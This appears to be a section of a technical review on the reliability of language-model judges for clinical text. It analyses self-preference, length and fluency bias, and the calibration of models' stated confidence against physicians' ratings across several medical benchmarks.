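MedQADE, a German benchmark from *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), does have physicians' ratings. Five models filled in the blank in 3,800 exam-style questions with a word or short term, and ten physicians marked the answers as correct or incorrect. All ten rated a core set of 200 questions. Two rated each of the other questions, and the tenth physician added a vote where those two left an answer unresolved. Nine models, including the five that wrote the answers, then marked all the answers using the same criteria.

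Gemini 3 Flash was the best judge on the core set. Its kappa with the physicians' consensus was 0.694 (95% CI 0.62 to 0.75), while individual physicians averaged 0.709 against the consensus of the other nine. Gemini 3 Flash's result is good for short factual answers, but it had written none of the answers it judged. The five models that had written answers were worse judges, with kappas from 0.327 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.595 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

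Philipp and colleagues measured self-preference as each model's marks for its own answers minus the average marks that judges from other model families gave the same answers. Four of the five models marked their own answers correct more often than those judges did, by 7.91 to 16.29 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, did so less often, by 4.42 points. Models also favoured answers from others in their family in five of six comparisons.

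These differences include each judge's general leniency. A judge that marks every model's answers correct 10 points more often than its peers do will show a bias of +10 on its own answers without favouring them. Subtracting the judge's difference from its peers on answers by unrelated models would correct for this. Comparing the judges with the physicians, who had reached a consensus on 98% of the answers, would be better still. Philipp and colleagues compared the models only with one another, so the study shows that most of these judges rated their own answers more favourably than other models did, but not how much of the difference was specific to their own answers.

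*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) had two older models write diagnostic reasoning about 40 rare cases, with progressively fewer clues. On a scale from 0 to 1, the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 rated its own work 0.882 and other judges rated that work 0.786, a gap of 0.096. GPT-4o-mini rated its own work 0.907 and other judges rated it 0.856, a gap of 0.051.

The paper calls HuatuoGPT's bias severe and GPT-4o-mini's moderate, but leniency may explain HuatuoGPT's larger gap. Among outputs that human experts had failed, HuatuoGPT passed all 138 for which it returned a valid score. GPT-4o-mini passed 47.9% of the failed outputs, the lowest share of the four judges, so leniency is less likely to explain its smaller gap.

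The experts also scored the two models' work, giving GPT-4o-mini an average of 0.867 and HuatuoGPT 0.699. If all these averages cover the same outputs, GPT-4o-mini overrated itself by 0.04, while the other judges scored it almost exactly as the experts did. HuatuoGPT overrated itself by 0.18 and the other judges overrated it by 0.09, so using a different model as the judge would have removed only half of the error.

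### Correcting for leniency

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measure self-preference in a way that does allow for leniency. Their judges decide whether an output meets one criterion at a time. The researchers take the criteria that an output failed and count how often a judge wrongly marks them as met. They then compare the rate for the judge's own outputs with its average rate for models from other families:

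ratio = O(own) / mean O(unrelated)

On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations, GPT-5 wrongly gave credit for 8.3% of the criteria that its own outputs failed, compared with 5.4% for unrelated models' outputs. The ratio is 1.54, where 1 would mean that the judge is equally generous to everyone. The gap in percentage points is small, but it raised GPT-5's overall score by more than 4 points out of 100 relative to how it scored other models, which could easily change which model leads a benchmark.

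Only six of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. Four had ratios clearly below 1, including Llama 4 Maverick at 0.71, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-oss-120B were close to 1. The HealthBench results also lack a human reference, because a vote among five models decided whether each criterion was met. Every judge's family had a member in that vote, which probably hid some self-preference. When the researchers removed each judge's family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

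The contrast with Ansari and colleagues, whose eight judges all favoured their own outputs, may be due to the task. In ranking, a judge compares its own answer with other models' answers, whereas it applies a criterion to one output at a time. On a test of following simple instructions, Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two outputs than when they checked criteria. The two contrasting studies also used different models, so the task may not fully explain the difference.

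A tag that a model attaches to a finding is closer to the single criterion, because the model has no other finding to rank it against. A developer should therefore not expect the +1.22 places to carry over, and needs to measure whether a particular model errs in its own favour rather than assume that every model does.

More reasoning doesn't seem to help. On the instruction-following test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 0.98 at its default setting and 1.55 to 1.63 when the researchers set a reasoning level, although the model became more accurate overall.

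### Recognition or familiarity

One explanation is that models recognise their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models used as judges could identify their own text on tasks such as news summarisation, and that those better at identifying it favoured it more strongly.

Pombal and colleagues tested whether models favour outputs they recognise as their own by asking nine open models whether they had written each output. On a coding benchmark, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs the models correctly claimed and 0.72 for their own outputs that they failed to claim. This is consistent with that theory, but it would also happen if models tended to claim any code they considered good. On HealthBench, the ratio for correctly claimed outputs was only 1.01.

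Showing judges which model wrote each answer did not strengthen their bias towards their own answers. This is evidence against recognition as the cause of the bias, unless the judges could already identify nearly all of their own answers without the names.

This seems to conflict with the study of city latitudes by Kumaran and colleagues, in which a model stuck to its earlier answer only when the prompt presented that answer as its own. But that model was deciding whether to change its answer, whereas Ansari and colleagues' judges were grading finished texts in a separate call. A model that tags its findings as it writes them could both stick to what it has just written and favour text like its own.

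That taste is the subject of *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri. They measured how familiar a text is to a judge by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

where N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability that the judge gives to token i after reading the ones before it. If a judge gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Lower values mean more predictable text.

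The judge models favoured low-perplexity text more than humans did, whether or not one of the texts was their own. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference may be a preference for familiar text.

*The Unreliable Judges* (Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for clinical writing. Six models strongly favoured AI-written answers over human-written ones, although neither the models nor 71 human experts could reliably tell them apart. This bias is towards AI text in general rather than a judge's own model, but it shows that a judge can favour a source without reliably identifying it.

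Ansari and colleagues' comparison of model families also points to familiarity. Judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The researchers caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it can't isolate the preference for a sibling. But if models had no preference for their sibling's answers, averaging in the sibling rankings would have roughly halved the effect, to about 0.6 places. It didn't fall at all, so models must have favoured their sibling's answers nearly as much as their own. Replacing a self-rating with a rating from another model in the same family would therefore probably do little to reduce the bias.

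Familiarity may not fully explain self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at the outputs most predictable to each judge, some self-preference remained on the coding benchmark (a ratio of 1.48). The ratio on HealthBench was 1.03, but this is weak evidence that familiarity explains self-preference in medical text. The check required access to the models' internal probabilities, so it covered only the nine open models, whose HealthBench ratios averaged about 1 even without this restriction. It excluded GPT-5, the judge with the clearest medical self-preference. Length doesn't give a consistent explanation either, since Ansari and colleagues found less self-preference on longer-than-usual answers and more on longer-than-usual conversations.

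### When writer and judge make the same mistake

Style and familiarity can hardly explain the result in MedQADE, where the answers were single terms with no layout and almost no wording. A simpler explanation fits better: a model that has wrongly learned that a drug is the right treatment will write its name in the blank, and the same error will later lead it to mark that answer correct. The judges did see a reference answer, but only for guidance. If this explanation is right, the model would also mark the answer correct if another model had written it.

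The coding results look like an extreme case. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, but only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' code had failed, a ratio of 20. Difficulty accounts for part of this gap, because strong models make subtler mistakes that are harder for any judge to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared outputs that were about equally hard to judge, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and to zero in the easiest. Much of the remaining gap could come from GPT-5 misreading a problem the same way when it writes the code and when it checks it.

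Models also share some mistakes with other models. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every model had failed, so any judge that passed an output was wrong. Judges from five families still agreed more than expected by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31 on instructions and 0.15 on code, which means they often passed the same bad outputs. A majority vote among the five reduced GPT-5's ratio on code from 20 to only about 4.

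For clinical findings, shared mistakes are probably a bigger problem than a bias towards familiar wording. Suppose a model misreads an abbreviation in a record and lists a condition that the patient doesn't have. If it misreads the abbreviation again when it reviews the list, it will approve the finding. A model from another family may also approve it if the abbreviation is confusing enough. Rewriting the finding in a neutral style would remove the familiar wording but wouldn't correct the error.

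### Urgency and severity ratings

None of these studies asked a model to rate how urgent or severe its own findings were. Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the wider web found no study in which a model did this and clinicians rated the same findings, though they may have missed one. IatroBench comes close, because Claude graded the severity of omissions in its own answers, but physicians graded too few of those answers to check Claude's grades.

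The closest comparison with a clinician concerns models acting as judges. *One note in three* (2026) counts errors in notes from three commercial AI scribes and grades each error's severity. To check the grading, a physician on the research team blindly graded 20 facts from Fox and colleagues' benchmark, which two models had already graded with the same rubric. The physician matched the models on 14 of the 20 facts (weighted kappa 0.63, 95% CI 0.32 to 0.86), and no grade differed by more than one level.

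The disagreement was mostly about the top grade. The models had graded seven facts critical, and the physician kept that grade for only three. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that judges overstate severity, but the sample was tiny and the physician had written the rubric. The facts also weren't the models' own findings, so the result isn't evidence for or against self-preference.

It is unclear whether self-preference would raise or lower a model's urgency ratings of its own findings, because a high urgency rating doesn't flatter the writer as a high quality rating does. Favouritism would more likely affect whether the model rates its finding as true, or how harmful it rates a mistake in its own text. In the example of the invented pneumothorax, a biased model would only need to leave the finding on the list for it to be tagged as highly urgent, since that is the correct tag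 for a tension pneumothorax.

Pombal and colleagues found that judges' extra tendency to credit their own failed outputs was stronger in HealthBench conversations about emergency referrals than in conversations without a labelled theme (odds ratio 2.15, approximate 95% interval 1.2 to 3.9). The interval is wide, and the reference was again a vote among models. Still, models' replies often convey less urgency than their labels, and a model checking its own reply may be unusually likely to miss this.

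A direct test wouldn't be difficult to run, because AI Consult already produces a colour alongside each piece of advice. Clinicians and other models could assign colours to the same advice without seeing AI Consult's. Comparing its colours with the other models' would show whether it rates its own advice differently, and comparing them with the clinicians' would show whether any difference makes its colours worse.

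## Do specific, fluent or long outputs earn higher ratings than they deserve?

A judge can be misled by who wrote a clinical statement, and may also rate it highly because it is specific, well written or long, even when it is wrong. Specificity is especially easy to mistake for quality, because a precise finding suggests that its author read the record carefully.

### Why specific claims are riskier

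Suppose a chest X-ray report describes a consolidation in the right lower lobe and nothing else, and a model lists three findings.

| What the model writes | Specificity | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-ray | low | yes |
| Right lower lobe consolidation | high | yes |
| 7 mm nodule in the left upper lobe | very high | no, invented |

A developer who keeps only the most specific finding will keep the invented one. This follows from a basic rule of probability. If a specific statement S implies a vaguer statement V, then V is true whenever S is, so

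P(S) = P(V) × P(S | V) ≤ P(V)

A 7 mm nodule in the left upper lobe implies a nodule in the left lung, which implies an abnormal X-ray. Each added detail is another chance to be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the patient has a nodule, and a 90% chance that the model gets each further detail (the lung, the lobe and the size) right if the earlier ones are right. The full statement then has a 66% chance of being true. Favouring specific statements without checking whether they are true therefore favours statements that are more likely to be wrong.

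The rule only compares a statement with vaguer versions of itself, so a specific finding can still be more likely than a vague finding about something else. Details also carry little risk when the model copies them from the record. If a radiologist measured a nodule at 7 mm, including the size makes a summary more useful and hardly less safe. The danger comes from details that the model supplies itself, and the specificity tag doesn't distinguish these from copied ones.

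When a model reports that something is absent, a broad claim is riskier than a specific one. "No abnormality" implies "no right lower lobe consolidation", along with the absence of everything else an X-ray can show. If the model gives "normal chest X-ray" a low specificity tag, it marks one of the strongest claims it could make as one of the most cautious.

A vague statement can be true but useless. "Abnormal chest X-ray" doesn't help a doctor decide whether to prescribe antibiotics or order a CT scan. In general, the less likely a statement seemed before anyone looked at the image, the more a doctor learns if it turns out to be true. A filter that kept only the safest statements would leave mostly useless ones. So specificity is worth rating, but only among findings that a separate step has already checked against the record.

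Asking a model for specifics can also produce false ones. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 36 scenarios about rare neuromuscular diseases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included no PubMed identifiers (the numbers that identify papers in a large medical database) until the prompt required one for every claim. It then produced 415 different identifiers, of which 12% belonged to papers about neuromuscular disease, 80% belonged to real papers in unrelated fields, and the rest didn't exist. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better, with 15% belonging to papers about neuromuscular disease. A doctor who looked up one of these identifiers would usually find a real paper, which makes the error easy to miss. The models were working from memory, and one that could search PubMed should do much better.

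### How models and clinicians rate specificity

Few studies seem to compare models' ratings of specificity with clinicians', and the closest ones don't measure how precisely a single finding is stated.

The closest evidence on specificity comes from Ahmed and colleagues, who had answers rated for "temporal precision". This meant whether an answer gives definite time windows, such as the age at which boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy usually lose the ability to walk. Two neurologists, one of them a trainee, rated 72 answers between them. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.34 with those of three language-model judges (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku), or 0.39 when the judges also received an audit of the answers' citations. This agreement was weak, though it was stronger than for the other four qualities in the study. The researchers suggest that time windows are easy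 to spot from the wording alone. If so, a judge could notice that an answer gives an age without knowing whether the age is right.

Counting details isn't a good substitute for a rating either. A program found 577 time-anchored claims in answers from the researchers' own system and none in ordinary answers from GPT-4.1. Yet three neurologists rated the two sets similarly for temporal precision, with differences of 0.17 to 0.57 on a five-point scale, none significant. The program may have missed time frames expressed in plain language, or the neurologists may have cared less about exact ages than the researchers expected.

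The same judges rated verifiability, or how easily a reader could trace the claims to published sources, much too high. GPT-4.1's ordinary answers contained almost no citations, but the judges gave them 4.34 out of 5, close to the 4.59 they gave the system that cited real papers. The three neurologists' averages for GPT-4.1 ranged from 2.35 to 3.03. With the citation audit in the prompt, the judges' score fell to 1.38, below all three neurologists' averages. The judges may at first have rated whether the claims could be checked in principle, rather than how easily a reader could check them.

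In mental health, specificity can also mean how well an answer is tailored to the person. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) used this definition in *CounselBench*, where 100 mental health professionals rated answers to questions from a counselling forum. The professionals agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82), so people can rate this quality consistently. Nine models rated the same answers on specificity and five other qualities, and most of their scores were higher than the professionals'.

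Llama 3.3's answers were the most specific, at 4.63 out of 5, and the professionals flagged 14% of them for advice that only a licensed professional should give. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave less specific answers, and 7% and 8% of them were flagged, respectively. Among the models, specificity seems to raise the risk of such advice, but human therapists' answers were the least specific and were flagged most often (17%), so the two don't always rise together.

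A separate specificity rating may also measure only a judge's overall impression. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, three judges rated 80 summaries for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. Their ratings of each quality had an average correlation of 0.87 with experts' ratings of the same quality, and correlated almost as strongly (0.85) with experts' ratings of the other three. The summaries may partly explain this, because they ranged from the output of simple word-frequency methods to that of language models, and the bad ones may have been bad in every way. Still, a developer who collects four tags per finding should check that the tags measure different things.

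### Fluent answers with the wrong diagnosis

Ajmal M. and colleagues designed CLExEval to separate how well an answer reads from whether it is right. Clinicians prepared five versions of each of its 40 rare cases:

1. the full case
2. the case without the name of the diagnosis
3. the case without the strongest clue
4. the case without the two strongest clues
5. a version with most of the telling details removed or made general

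Two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the answers of GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1 on seven qualities, each from 0 to 1. On the version with the fewest clues, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.881 for communication but only 0.453 for diagnostic precision. The illusion gap, defined as the communication score minus the diagnostic precision score, was 0.428 on this version and averaged 0.225 across all five.

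The gap shows that GPT-4o-mini kept writing well when its diagnoses got worse. But a large gap doesn't prove that an answer is misleading. If a case no longer contains enough information for a diagnosis, a clear and honest answer should also score high for communication and low for precision. The precision score combines accuracy with specificity, so a correct but vague diagnosis would also widen the gap. The communication and precision scores had a correlation of 0.48, so fluency still gave some indication of precision.

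A second test shows more directly how judges score bad answers. The researchers collected 142 outputs that the experts had scored 0.25 or lower and gave them to four judges, along with the full case, the scoring criteria and the correct diagnosis. An output passed if the judge scored it 0.75 or higher.

| Judge | Failed outputs that it passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | 138 of 138 | 100% |
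| Llama 3.1 8B | 126 of 142 | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 80 of 141 | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 | 47.9% |

(Two judges returned a few scores that the researchers couldn't use.)

In one case, the patient had pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. HuatuoGPT's reasoning mentioned clues that pointed to it, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage slightly further along. The experts scored the diagnosis 0, but the automated judges scored it 1 even though they had the correct answer.

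The paper describes all 142 outputs as clinically incorrect, which seems too strong. A low score on any of the seven qualities put an output in the set, so some may have had the right diagnosis but a poor discussion of the alternatives. GPT-4o-mini passed 15.5% of the outputs that had failed on diagnostic precision, but 97.0% of those that had failed on their reasoning about alternatives. A judge can compare a diagnosis with the correct one, but it has no answer key for the reasoning. Even so, 15.5% is a lot of wrong diagnoses to pass when the judge has the correct one to compare them with.

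Ajmal M. and colleagues think the judges passed wrong answers because the answers were fluent. They may be right, but the test doesn't isolate fluency, because nobody rewrote the same answers in clumsy prose to see whether the judges would then fail them. The judges are small or old models and may just be bad at comparing an answer with a reference. The set also contains no good outputs, so it can't show whether GPT-4o-mini distinguished good outputs from bad ones better than the other judges or just gave lower scores.

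### Do newer judges do better?

No one seems to have published a rerun of this test on current models. The nearest results suggest that newer judges are much better at narrow checks. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 extracted the diagnoses from other models' answers and found where a given diagnosis stood in a list. A clinician checked this and similar work and found precision of at least 0.95 and recall of at least 0.96. These tasks concern what a text contains, so good prose is unlikely to influence the result.

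*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* found that recent open-weight models still make mistakes in broader judgements of German clinical text. When a model judge replaced the expert panel, it missed 10% of the major or critical errors (95% CI 5% to 18%) and reversed the winner in 41.7% of comparisons between two texts. The miss rate is far below CLExEval's 47.9%, though the tasks differ. The set-up that caught the most failures also raised many false alarms.

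Newer judges may also still give fluent writing higher ratings. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), two clinical experts and three model judges (Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of DeepSeek V4) rated fictional cases generated from either a detailed specification or a simple prompt. The experts rated the simple-prompt cases as less clear than the specified ones (2.30 against 2.88), while all three judges rated them as slightly clearer. The paper attributes this to judges preferring simple, fluent prose. That is plausible, but the two sets of cases differed in content as well as style.

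### Longer answers rank higher

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models ranked one another's answers to clinicians' questions. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better (95% CI 1.20 to 1.43) and a score 0.59 points higher out of 5. The analysis compared answers to the same question rated by the same judge, and controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list. The result therefore isn't explained only by the best models writing the longest answers. In simulated consultations the association was stronger, at 1.66 to 3.00 places.

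This doesn't show that length alone raised the rank. Longer answers usually contain more, and the criteria included completeness, which extra content can improve. A model may also write more when it knows more about the question. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers would have had to pad or trim the same answer without changing its substance. Physicians might also prefer the longer answers.

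Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split a judge's preference into the amount of information in an answer, which grows with length, and qualities such as correctness, which don't depend on length. A judge that rewards information isn't necessarily making a mistake, but unless it also checks that information, an invented nodule raises the rating as much as a real one.

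*The Unreliable Judges* comes closer to isolating the effect of length. The researchers paired answers with the wrong questions and had models score them again. Long answers kept their high scores, but short answers didn't. If long answers had scored higher only because they addressed the question more fully, they should have lost that advantage when mismatched. A judge might still give credit for accurate but irrelevant medical statements, but for a clinician that would itself be a serious fault.

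The researchers also altered a judge's internal activity while it graded, and concluded that verbosity was a major cause of the models' bias towards AI-written answers. The 71 human experts' scores didn't vary with length.

But clinicians do sometimes favour longer answers. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had six Rwandan clinicians and five models rate about 3,000 answers to community health workers' questions. The table shows how much each standard deviation of extra length multiplied the odds of a higher rating, so 1 means no effect.

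| Rater | Odds ratio for length |
|---|---|
| MedGemma | 1.11 |
| Clinicians | 1.20 |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 |

If the clinicians' slight preference reflects real quality, only the excess above 1.20 is undeserved. That excess is large for Gemini and Claude, even though the prompt told every model not to let length affect its ratings. The study didn't test a prompt without this instruction, so the instruction may have helped a little, but it didn't remove the excess.

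Claude's result also shows why matching clinicians on average isn't enough. Its overall scores were closer to theirs than any other judge's, yet it favoured long answers far more than they did. GPT-5 favoured length as much as the clinicians did, but was much harsher overall. Lowering all of a judge's scores would correct leniency, but it would still leave a long, padded answer ranked above a short, accurate one.

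Most of the judges were also too lenient about irrelevant content, but Williams and colleagues found no similar leniency about omissions. This can be consistent with the finding by Fox and colleagues that judges missed most omissions, because the two studies measured different things. A judge's completeness scores can be about right on average without the judge detecting which fact is missing from a particular answer.

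Leniency about extra content could reward a model for inventing clinical findings. A list of ten findings may get a better overall rating than a list of five, even if the model invented the extra five. Rating each finding separately would remove the reward for a longer list, but an invented size or location could still make a single finding look better.

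## Does a model's stated confidence show when its rating is wrong?

A developer who expects some ratings to be wrong might ask the model to state its confidence in each one as a number. The developer could then send the low-confidence ratings to a clinician. The model generates this stated confidence as text, so it may not match the probabilities the model computes internally.

A model's stated confidence refers to whatever the prompt asks about. The model could correctly give 99% confidence to the tag "urgency: high" for the tension pneumothorax it invented. To catch the invention, the developer has to ask the model how likely it is that the record supports the finding.

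### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence, typically ten, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m and n is the total. A value of 0 is perfect, and 0.10 means an average gap of 10 percentage points.

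Discrimination measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Here AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

Suppose two models each list 100 findings, of which 80 are right.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 80 right findings | 80% | 98% |
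| Confidence on the 20 wrong findings | 80% | 92% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.17 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |

A developer who wants to filter findings needs discrimination, meaning confidence that separates correct ratings from wrong ones, before calibration. The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find the 20 errors. The second model is badly overconfident, but dropping every finding below 95% confidence would remove all its errors and keep every correct finding.

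### Exam questions

Most of the evidence comes from medical exams. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions, made up of 655 licensing-exam questions and two rewordings of each. The models chose an answer and divided 100% confidence among the four options.

Average confidence was 76.1% on right answers and 74.4% on wrong ones. GPT-4o had a wider gap than most, with 64.4% on right answers and 59.0% on wrong ones, but the gap was still small compared with how much its confidence varied between questions. Qwen2-7B was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

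Omar and colleagues instead emphasise that less accurate models tended to be more confident, with a correlation of −0.40 between accuracy and confidence. The P value of .001 seems to come from counting each model in each specialty as a separate observation. With only 12 models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. The correlation also wouldn't help a clinician who uses one model decide which of its answers to doubt.

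Newer models are better calibrated. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 Indian medical exam questions, 100 in each of 20 specialties. After answering each question, the model received a second prompt containing the question and its answer, and rated how certain the answer was.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
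|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

A model can get numbers this good without any ability to spot its errors. Claude's accuracy was close to 90% in most specialties. If a program had attached 90% confidence to each of Claude's answers, its calibration error would have been below 0.05, lower than that of Claude's own ratings, but its AUC would have been 0.5, no better than chance.

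Average calibration error also varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. A hospital that checks only the overall figure could miss a problem in one department. The researchers didn't control for how hard the questions were, so the specialty itself may not be the cause.

There is some evidence that GPT-5's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from the same collection. GPT-5 answered 82.8% correctly, with an average confidence of 80.9%. About a fifth of its wrong answers had a confidence of roughly 80% or more, compared with 83% of GPT-4o's. However, the paper doesn't report how many right answers also had low confidence.

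*Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no positive relationship between confidence and accuracy. The correlation was −0.09 for ChatGPT-5 and −0.07 for Gemini 2.5. The published P values suggest that the test had only about 100 questions, so a modest positive relationship is still possible.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions that weren't specifically medical. Larger models and more reasoning generally improved calibration, but newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones, so developers can't assume that an upgrade will help.

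### Predicting complications after a brain haemorrhage

The best recent test on real patients comes from an intensive care unit in Antalya, Türkiye. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) studied 216 patients who had bled around the brain from a burst aneurysm. After such a bleed, some patients develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, in which part of the brain gets too little blood.

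GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive care specialists predicted each patient's risk of a complication from the data available on day 1, then with day 3 added, then with day 5 added. The model gave a risk category (low, moderate or high), a probability of the complication and its confidence in the estimate. A separate panel of three specialists, who didn't see the predictions, judged that 60 patients had developed the complication and 141 hadn't, with the outcome unclear for another 15.

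The model's average confidence was 74.0 to 74.6 on correct predictions and 73.0 to 73.1 on wrong ones. About a quarter of its high-confidence predictions (75 or more) were wrong. Its low-confidence predictions were wrong more often, so confidence gave some information about correctness, but not enough to use as a filter. Roughly a third of all predictions were wrong at the cut-offs the researchers used to calculate sensitivity and specificity. If they judged correctness by the same cut-offs, keeping only the high-confidence predictions would have lowered the error rate a little.

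The probability was much more useful than the confidence. Its AUC for identifying patients who developed the complication was 0.70 to 0.75, close to the specialists' 0.71 to 0.76, and it was reasonably well calibrated, though somewhat too high by day 5. It was also more consistent when the researchers ran 20 patients' cases three times. The intraclass correlation, where 1 means identical results, was 0.968 for the probability and 0.527 for the confidence. Because the confidence varied that much on the same patient data, it can't be a precise measure of how reliable the prediction is.

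A developer should probably ask the model how likely an event is, such as a complication, rather than how confident it is in a category. A probability near 50% already shows that the model's evidence is inconclusive.

The model also gave false reassurance less often than the specialists did. False reassurance here means giving a low-risk rating to a patient who later developed the complication.

| | GPT-5.5 Thinking | First specialist | Second specialist |
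|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the complication rated low risk | 3.3% to 11.7% | 11.7% to 15.0% | 16.7% to 23.3% |
| All evaluations rated low risk | 21.8% | about 40% | about 40% |
| Evaluations of patients without the complication rated low risk | 30.5% | about 53% | about 53% |

The last two rows explain the first. The model used "low" about half as often, so it had fewer chances to use it wrongly.

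A fairer comparison is the share of low-risk ratings that were wrong. The published figures imply that this was about 9% for the model and roughly 10% and 14% for the specialists. The model's low-risk ratings were therefore about as trustworthy as the specialists', but it gave them to far fewer patients. A hospital might accept that trade-off for such a dangerous complication.

### Confidence on serious errors

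Average calibration error can hide poor calibration where errors do the most harm, but few studies seem to report calibration by severity. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, report it for a small diagnostic model they built to run offline on a laptop in clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. The model's overall calibration error was 0.275, and its calibration was worst for critical conditions.

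Poor calibration is especially concerning here, but the result is based on only ten test cases across four levels of severity, so one different answer could have changed the order. The test cases also came from the same templates as much of the training data, so calibration on real patients could be worse. Walusimbi and colleagues sensibly chose not to make the probabilities the main thing clinicians see. Their interface shows the diagnoses in rank order with a bar and a severity label.

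*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined the severity of errors in a larger sample. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered simulated patients' questions about 200 radiology reports. Each model also rated its confidence in its own answer from 1 to 10, in the same output. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 12,000 answers, and radiologists checked 1,200 of them.

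The models' confidence scores hardly varied. GPT-4o mini rated its confidence 9 on 84.0% of its answers, and Grok rated its confidence 10 on 69.2%. The correlation between confidence and quality was at most 0.124. Keeping only the GPT-4o mini answers with a score of 8 or more would have left the share of inadequate answers at 16.1%, the same as without the filter.

Of the 146 serious errors listed in the results (the abstract gives a total of 131), 88.4% had a confidence score of 8 or more. The researchers conclude that confidence is unreliable for all three models, but a low score from Claude was a useful warning. Ten of Claude's 26 serious errors had a score below 8, while the published rates imply that only about 3% of all its answers scored that low. A high score did not rule out a serious error, since the other 16 had scores of 8 or more. The correlation does not reflect the value of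 Claude's low scores because they were so rare.

Other models use the confidence scale similarly. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), models that checked reports for errors such as the wrong side or severity mostly rated their confidence 5 out of 5, whether or not the prompt told them to act as radiologists.

Confidence scores that rarely vary can't separate right answers from wrong ones well, because most comparisons end in a tie. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested MedGemma on images of bowel tissue and found that the model stated the same confidence for both images in 92% of pairs. If pairs of one right and one wrong answer tied equally often, the AUC couldn't have been above 0.54. Confidence didn't separate right from wrong answers with one prompt or several close variants of it, but it did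 with a restructured prompt. If one prompt produces useless scores, a substantially different one is therefore worth trying.

### Declining to answer

A model can also express doubt by abstaining. In MedQADE, the German benchmark of short exam answers, Philipp and colleagues let both the physicians and the nine judges abstain instead of marking an answer correct or incorrect. The physicians abstained more often on questions the panel considered harder, while seven of the nine judges abstained in at most 0.51% of their evaluations.

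| Rater | Abstained, easiest questions | Abstained, hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.68% | 13.74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.08% | 1.38% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.26% | 7.50% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.86% | 3.62% |

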